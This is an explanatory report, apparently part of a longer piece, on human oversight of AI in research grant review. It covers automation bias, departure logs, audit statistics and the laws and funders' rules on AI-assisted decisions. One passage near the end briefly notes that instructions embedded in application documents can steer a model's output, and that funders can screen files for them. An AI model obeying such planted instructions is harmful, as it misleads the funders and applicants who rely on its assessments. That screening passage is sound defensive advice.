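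De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons for this, though a study of past decisions can't establish which mattered most. Staff heard what the caller said and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and new recruits might not do as well. The tool gave only a score. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded staff not to open the records.

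A grant reviewer can read the application, but it rarely contains a fact that refutes an AI's assessment of "not good enough". Some errors are also easier to spot than others. At the hotline, a score of zero looks wrong when the records show years of previous calls, whereas a model that always marks down small-language projects will give a reasonable-sounding objection each time. Funders can copy some of the hotline's conditions by giving reviewers the full file and enough time to read it, and by having them assess part of every round without AI so that they keep the skill.

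### When is it wrong to follow the AI?

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the "weak" form, which they regard as negligence, people follow the machine without looking at contrary evidence that they could easily have consulted. In the "strong" form, people have seen that evidence and follow the machine anyway, treating its output as more authoritative than their own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues say this undermines both people's autonomy and their duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high.

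One study cited as an example of strong automation bias asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, the experts replaced their own figure with the AI's. The switch improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. That split could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that switching did net harm, but the experts who switched were no better than chance at judging when to switch.

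Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people trust a tool too much when their trust exceeds what its performance warrants, however unsure of themselves they are. They are answering the objection that unsure people may be rational to trust a tool with a good record. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a system was trained on data from few gig-economy workers, yet lets its assessment override the officer's own favourable view of such an applicant. A reviewer who knows that a model was trained on few small-language projects is in the same position.

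This standard allows reviewers to change a score, and the UK figures suggest that some movement towards the AI's score can be an improvement. But the reviewer should be able to justify the change with something in the application, and the AI's score alone is not enough.

A funder also cannot blame reviewers for every error. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude cases in which people had no reasonable chance to check the machine, for example because their workload was impossible. A funder that allows two and a half minutes per application makes careful checking impossible and should take responsibility for the resulting errors.

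### How oversight rules can protect a bad tool

Ben Green argues more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people can't reliably prevent the harms of flawed algorithms, so rules requiring human oversight do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security. Under such a rule, an agency can adopt an inaccurate or biased tool, point to the person who signs off each decision, and avoid responsibility when the tool causes harm. CRANE's promise, for example, may have reassured applicants, but it didn't protect those the AI rejected at triage.

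Staff in Allegheny caught some serious errors, which counts against the strongest reading of Green's argument. But it doesn't answer his main point, that an agency can't assume its own staff will do the same. A funder should test this before relying on human oversight, for instance by including deliberately wrong recommendations in a shadow trial and counting how many of them reviewers reject. If reviewers follow most of them, requiring reviewers to sign the form won't help.

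### What the log should contain

A departure log records what the AI advised and what people then did. It is most useful if reviewers score first and the system locks their scores before showing the AI's advice. Several MIT Solve screeners interviewed afterwards wanted to form their own opinion first, although Lane and colleagues note that this would take more time and effort.

Suppose three reviewers assess the same application on a six-point scale, on which they would normally pass anything that scores 4 or more.

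| Log entry | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, locked first | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| AI's advice, as displayed | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Final decision | Pass | Reject | Reject |
| Reason | The AI overlooked the pilot data | The sample is too small, as the AI says | There is no control group |
| Approved by | Panel chair | Panel chair | Panel chair |

Carla would have rejected the application anyway, but Ben changed his mind. Without the locked scores, they would look the same, because both agreed with the AI. Changes like Ben's may be common. In the MIT Solve experiment, 24 per cent of screeners rejected applications on matters of judgement without seeing the AI's advice, and 56 per cent did so after reading its reasons. If the advice led nobody to accept an application they would otherwise have rejected, more than half of the screeners who agreed with the AI did so because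 of its advice.

Locking reviewers' scores before they see AI advice doesn't stop them from deferring to it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a game in which players first judged whether a partner would cooperate, then received advice. Among players who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent cooperated when given advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. But locked scores do let a funder see how often reviewers defer and whether their changes were improvements.

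Reviewers may also enter a careless first score just to see the AI's advice. If a reviewer gives every application a 4 within a minute of opening it, the log will show independent judgements the reviewer never made. The funder should check the spread and timing of first scores, and keep the AI's advice out of the reviewer's other documents.

Some schemes have no such first score because people see only applications the AI has already flagged, as the checkers at "la Caixa" normally do. A funder can get a first score by mixing flagged and unflagged applications without telling the checkers which are which.

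### Reasons for agreeing as well as departing

Requiring an explanation only when a reviewer departs from the AI's advice, as many organisations would naturally do, makes agreement the easier choice. If an explanation takes ten minutes, a panellist who departs on six of forty applications has an extra hour's work, while a colleague who accepts all the advice has none. The extra work matters most in close cases, where a reviewer who leans only slightly towards passing an application the AI would reject may not think the difference is worth ten minutes.

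Departing from AI advice also exposes people to blame. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the accuracy of risk-assessment tools but preferred to use them because the tools made their decisions less risky for them personally and professionally. They also cite American doctors who risk being flagged as overprescribers if they go against a prescription-monitoring system. If a funder's log names only the reviewers who departed from the AI's advice, it will be easy to identify a reviewer who backed a project that failed, but nobody will ask about the good projects that other reviewers rejected because the AI advised it.

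The log should therefore require a one-sentence reason for every decision, and each reason should refer to something in the application. At two minutes each, 200 reasons would take under seven hours in total, shared among the panel. "I agree with the AI" shouldn't count as a reason, and the funder should watch for reasons copied from the AI's text.

Following AI advice should require the same level of approval as departing from it. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a mandatory label but not to follow one. They still departed about a third of the time, though they might have done so more often without this requirement. A funder could have the approver read the decision and the reviewer's reason without seeing what the AI advised. If a senior official later reverses a departure, the reversal should be logged as a separate entry under that official's name.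 Otherwise, it would look in the final record as if the reviewer had agreed with the AI.

### 200 recommendations, 40 of them wrong

Suppose an AI recommends passing or rejecting each of 200 applications and is wrong about 40. Reviewers depart from its advice 30 times, and 20 of those departures are right.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agreed | 150 | 20 | 170 |
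| Reviewers departed | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The reviewers corrected 20 of the AI's 40 errors but added 10 of their own, so their oversight reduced the number of wrong decisions from 40 to 30.

A log that recorded only departures would contain 30 entries, 20 of which corrected an AI error. An official could truthfully report those 20 corrections, but the log would omit the 20 AI errors that reviewers accepted, which make up two-thirds of the remaining wrong decisions.

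To find these errors, the funder has to take a random sample of the 170 agreed cases and have each one fully reviewed again by people who don't know what the AI or the first reviewers decided. A sample of 17 would contain two errors on average, but about one time in nine it would contain none. A sample of 50 would contain about six on average and would almost always contain at least one. If it contained exactly six, the funder would estimate about 20 errors among the 170 cases, with a margin of error of about 13.

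That assumes the auditors are always right, which grant reviewers aren't. If they reviewed all 170 cases and were right 80 per cent of the time, they would on average overturn 16 of the 20 wrong decisions, but also 30 of the 150 correct ones. They would therefore overturn 46 decisions, or 27 per cent, when only 12 per cent were wrong.

The funder can correct for this if it knows how accurate the auditors are. Let *a* be the chance that an audit reaches the right answer and *d* the share of decisions that the audits overturn:

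True error rate = (*d* − (1 − *a*))/(2*a* − 1)

With *d* at 0.27 and *a* at 0.8, this gives 0.07/0.6, or about 12 per cent. To estimate *a*, the funder can have two teams audit the same cases. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on *a*² + (1 − *a*)² of cases, which is 68 per cent when *a* is 0.8. A shared bias would make the teams look more accurate than they are.

The funder should audit some departures in the same way, since it can't otherwise know that 20 of the 30 were right. It should also sample agreed rejections more heavily than agreed passes, because later reviewers will see the passes anyway.

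### Why the departure rate proves little

Departing from the AI reduces errors only if more than half of the departures are right. When there are two possible decisions:

Errors left = AI's errors + departures − 2 × right departures

The table applies this to five imaginary panels, each with 200 recommendations.

| Panel | AI's errors | Departures | Right departures | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
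| The panel above | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Departs at random | 40 | 30 | 6 | 58 |
| Departs very often | 40 | 80 | 35 | 50 |
| Rarely departs from a poor model | 40 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| Rarely departs from a good model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The panel that departs at random has the same 15 per cent departure rate as the panel above but leaves almost twice as many errors. The panel that departs very often catches 35 of the AI's 40 errors but also overturns 45 correct recommendations, so it does worse than the AI would have done alone.

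People may depart from AI advice too often because of algorithm aversion, a tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that when an AI is more accurate than people, human involvement tends to make its decisions worse. In the article's hypothetical example, a diagnostic system is right 90 per cent of the time and doctors 80 per cent. If each diagnosis had two possible answers and their mistakes were independent, the doctors would disagree with the system in 26 cases out of 100 and be right in only eight of them.

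A low departure rate is just as ambiguous. The last two panels both depart from 2 per cent of recommendations, but one accepts 36 errors and the other accepts none. Reviewers may also stop checking as a model improves. The HBS AI Institute describes a field experiment with recruiters by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who warns that people working with a high-quality AI risk "falling asleep at the wheel". If a model is wrong once in 50 applications, a careful reviewer may read 49 files without finding an error, and may well skim the one that contains it.

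Some systems also leave people few chances to depart from AI advice. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool, developed after working with researchers, that sorts applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". Staff have to decide only the last group, though MIT Solve also describes further checks on the AI's work. Because the AI gives no verdict on the "To Review" applications, staff have no advice to depart from when they decide them, and a departure rate would give no information about the applications the AI had passed or failed.

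A funder that publishes its departure rate should therefore also publish the share of audited departures that were right and the estimated error rate among cases where reviewers agreed with the AI. It should report both figures separately for rejections and for the types of project it worries about, because reviewers could correct most of the AI's errors overall and still accept nearly every mistaken rejection of a small-language proposal.

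## What do laws and funders' rules require?

A funder that keeps a full log of AI advice and of when people departed from it can still refuse to show any of it to a rejected applicant, unless a law or the funder's own rules require disclosure. Few of the relevant laws mention grants. Most apply only when an AI assessment has enough influence on a decision, and they differ on how much is enough.

### When a score counts as the decision

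The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, the article is easy to avoid, because a funder could have an official sign every rejection and say that the official had decided.

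The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

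The CJEU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU also worried that if scoring didn't count as a decision, nobody would have to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

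The court looked at how much weight the score carried in practice, not its formal role. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling relied on a factual finding about what lenders did with the scores. A funder's position would also depend on what its staff do with the AI's advice. At the "la Caixa" Foundation in 2025, people rejected 76 of the 122 proposals that the models had flagged, or 62 per cent, which is well short of "almost all". But the court didn't set a percentage, so it isn't clear how much higher the figure would have to be.

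A high percentage also doesn't prove that people defer to the model, because the model may flag only hopeless proposals. A log with locked first scores would help the funder show whether people are deferring.

The ruling may not apply to grants in the same way. A funder that runs its own model has the score and whatever can be known about how the model produced it, so the gap that worried the court doesn't arise. A funder that buys scores from a supplier is in much the same position as SCHUFA's customers. The GDPR protects people, not organisations, and the formal applicant is often a university. But a proposal contains a lot of information about the researcher who wrote it. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data, and a proposal and its reviews are quite similar.

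Where Article 22 applies, it prohibits the automated decision unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A consent box on the application form would be a weak defence, because a researcher who needs the grant can't easily refuse. Even under an exception, the applicant must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a person to intervene.

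The applicant is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, the CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. A funder couldn't simply pass on a language model's written reasons, because they may not describe how the model reached its score.

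EU governments agreed a negotiating position for amending the GDPR on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). An early draft of that position dropped a proposed rewrite of Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the omission. Negotiations start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

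The UK loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result. If a proposal counts as personal data, the applicants whom CRANE's AI rejected before anyone had read their work would have a good argument that CRANE had to give them all of these protections.

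### Does the EU AI Act cover grants?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets much more detailed duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must log events automatically and be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override their output. An organisation that uses one must keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

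An auditor of grant decisions would want nearly all of this, but kept for longer. A funded project may not have hired anyone after six months, so a funder that wants to compare its model's scores with results will need to keep the logs for years.

Most grants probably don't qualify as high-risk. The nearest category covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services". The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include unemployment benefit, social housing and home care, but not research grants. They also exclude systems that assess companies' claims for costs, and a project grant to a university is more like one of those claims than like unemployment benefit. Fellowships are less clear, because the Act separately lists systems that select people for jobs, and a fellowship often pays a named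 person's salary.

The examples are still useful to funders, because many of them have a close equivalent in grant review.

| AI's task in a benefits office | Commission's classification | Nearest task in grant review |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest who should assess an application | Outside the category | Matching reviewers |
| Translate an application | In the category but exempt | Translating a proposal |
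| Summarise reports that the official must also check | In the category but exempt | Summarising reviews for a panel |
| Flag applications for a person to investigate | High-risk | Flagging grants or applicants |
| Make a first assessment that determines which cases get a full examination | High-risk | Triage |

The exemption for summaries applies only if the official reviews the relevant information in the reports themselves. A panellist who reads only the summaries of forty files would not meet that condition. In the Commission's example, triage is high-risk even when an official decides which cases to send on, because the AI's first assessment is a decisive step. More generally, Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. A funder therefore couldn't avoid the category by promising that people make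 the final decision.

The Commission presented those guidelines in May 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, they have no timetable for adoption and will not be binding even when final.

The EU has also postponed these duties for this part of the high-risk list, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A public funder that adopts a triage model in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before these duties applied, if they apply to grants at all.

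Technopolis Group argues that public funders should take similar precautions whether or not a system is legally high-risk, since one that isn't can still have a large effect on who gets money. It wants funders to record the tool's purpose, the tool's version, which part of the application it analysed, the responsible reviewer, and whether that person accepted, amended or rejected the output. It bases this partly on older principles of public administration, such as the duty to give reasons. An authority that can't reconstruct how it reached an assessment will struggle to defend the decision in court, even if no AI law applies.

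### Lower thresholds in Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, covers federal systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. A funder within its scope therefore couldn't avoid the Directive by having an official sign the rejections. The Directive does not apply to systems in a test environment, so it would not cover a shadow trial.

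Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. The department must tell people that it will use automation and how they can challenge its decisions, and it must explain and document those decisions. A person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, but the system can decide alone at the lower two, so a grant model's classification would matter a great deal. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, but publishing the answers gives outsiders a chance to dispute them.

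In the United States, federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as civil rights or access to government programmes. This applies even when a person oversees the system. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and train the people who oversee them. They must also give affected people timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal.

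Agencies decide which of their own systems are high-impact, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. In its 2024 memorandum, OMB also told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them. OMB dropped this from the 2025 memorandum, which makes the right to appeal much harder to use.

These thresholds matter most for a model with a modest role. A model with one vote in three would probably be neither the principal basis for a decision nor as strong an influence as SCHUFA's scores, but it would still assist the decision in the Canadian sense. A model that rejected applications that no person had read would exceed all three thresholds, if the rules covered that kind of decision.

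### Tools in and out of the public inventory

OMB requires most US agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses each year, and applicants can check these inventories for AI tools. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI in the data OMB released in April 2026, according to FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants*.

The Department of Labor's inventory lists a tool that checks grant documents for anomalies, delays and compliance problems. According to records FedScoop obtained through a public records request, the tool compares quarterly performance reports with the original award requirements, its findings are advisory, and people make all the decisions. An inventory entry therefore lets outsiders know what records to request, even if it doesn't show how often staff follow the tool's findings.

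Nextgov/FCW found no such entry in the Transportation Department's inventory for its tool that checks lead researchers' foreign links. The department may have started using the tool after publishing the inventory earlier in the year. It did not answer Nextgov's request for comment. The Vanguard USA relays that Neil Chaudhry, the department's senior adviser for AI, described the tool at a conference on 14 October but didn't name the vendor or model, or say how many grants it had reviewed.

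Chaudhry said the screening follows money through several layers of venture capital funds and does not select people by nationality. But a researcher may know nothing about the investors behind a company's investors, and a wrong link at any layer could make an innocent applicant look suspicious. The applicant might be able to correct the mistake in an email if the department showed them the finding.

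The Pentagon plans to use AI for similar checks on the professors it funds. Its inspector general found that two staff members were overseeing more than 27,000 research awards, according to Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). Writing a paper with a scientist in China isn't enough to disqualify a researcher, so the Pentagon must assess each person's funding and affiliations. University representatives told Military Times that AI-assisted assessments had previously drawn false conclusions about such collaborations. OMB's inventory rule exempts the Defense Department, so the public may never see an entry for this tool.

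OMB is also working on AI that could help agencies judge whether grants fit the president's agenda. FedScoop reports that OMB's director, Russell Vought, told a House hearing in mid-2026 that agencies would use the technology together with OMB and that it would not replace the officials who make the decisions. He said that no grants had been flagged with such a tool and that he didn't think the government had awarded a contract for one yet. Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez objected that an AI system is neither accountable to Congress nor necessarily auditable.

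US officials have already used a model to pick humanities grants to cancel, so Vought's assurance about who decides is worth checking. To do that, Congress would need more than an inventory entry. It would also need to know what instructions the tool was given, which grants it flagged and how many of those officials chose to keep.

### Reviewers' chatbots and funders' own models

Funders' rules mostly concern what reviewers do with AI. In 2023 NIH banned its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Its main reason was confidentiality, since a reviewer who pastes an application into a chatbot can't know where the text will be stored or who will see it. NIH officials also argued that NIH chooses reviewers for their individual expertise, and that AI-written critiques would make reviews more alike.

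Under its 2024 policy, UKRI likewise tells reviewers and panellists not to use generative AI in their assessments, to protect confidentiality and the integrity of peer review. The European Research Council issued guidelines in 2026. According to Technopolis Group, the council has stressed that reviewers must not delegate evaluation to AI and that applications must stay confidential.

These bans leave open whether a funder can use a model itself. Technopolis Group reports that the Research Council of Finland forbids staff, reviewers and decision-makers from entering applications or reviews into generative AI tools. The council does run its own machine-learning tools for analysis, but these don't review applications or decide on funding.

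A funder's own closed system can address the confidentiality concern, provided the supplier doesn't keep the applications or train on them. It also makes some other risks easier to manage. For example, the European guidelines on generative AI in research warn that instructions embedded in documents can influence a model's output without the user's knowledge. A funder can check every file for such instructions before its model processes it, while a reviewer using a private chatbot probably won't.

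If a funder bans reviewers from using chatbots solely because of confidentiality, it can consistently test its own model on a secure system, as UKRI is planning to do with past applications. But a secure system does not ensure that applicants get an expert's own judgement, so a funder whose ban is meant to protect that needs a further argument before it counts a model's assessment in its decisions.

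*Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook that the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) published in June 2025, gives funders practical advice. The project behind it held twelve workshops with funders on subjects such as human oversight, impact assessment and documentation, according to RoRI's *GRAIL*. The handbook explains the methods, sets out the steps of an AI project and includes case studies from participating funders. According to Technopolis Group, it advises funders to start with people and problems instead of the technology. The handbook is voluntary, so applicants have no one to complain to if a funder ignores it.

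The project's partners included private foundations, such as "la Caixa" and Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation. This is helpful because most of the laws don't cover such foundations. The GDPR applies to private organisations too, but the AI Act's benefits category covers only public authorities and those acting for them, and the Canadian and OMB rules apply to federal bodies. A private American foundation that funds only American researchers could therefore use a model to reject applications, and tell no one, without breaking any of the rules discussed here, though other laws, such as those against discrimination, might still apply.

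The table shows what each rule requires where it applies.

| Rule | Notice to applicants | Logs | Human review | Reasons | Appeal | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes | Enough to show compliance | On request | Yes, including the logic used | Right to contest | AI advice without a strong influence on the decision |
| UK data law | Yes | Enough to show compliance | On request | Information about the decision | Right to contest | Decisions with meaningful human involvement |
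| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, for at least six months | Yes | Yes, on request | Complaint to a regulator | Probably most research grants; private foundations' grants, unless another category applies |
| Canada's Directive | Yes | Yes | At the two higher levels | Yes | Must explain existing routes | Tests, provincial funders and private foundations |
| OMB's memorandum | No, only a public inventory | Not for each decision | Yes | No | Where appropriate | AI that isn't a principal basis, systems with waivers, and private foundations |
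| NIH, ERC and UKRI rules for reviewers | No | No | The reviewer must do the assessment | No | No | The funder's own use of AI, and other funders, including private foundations |
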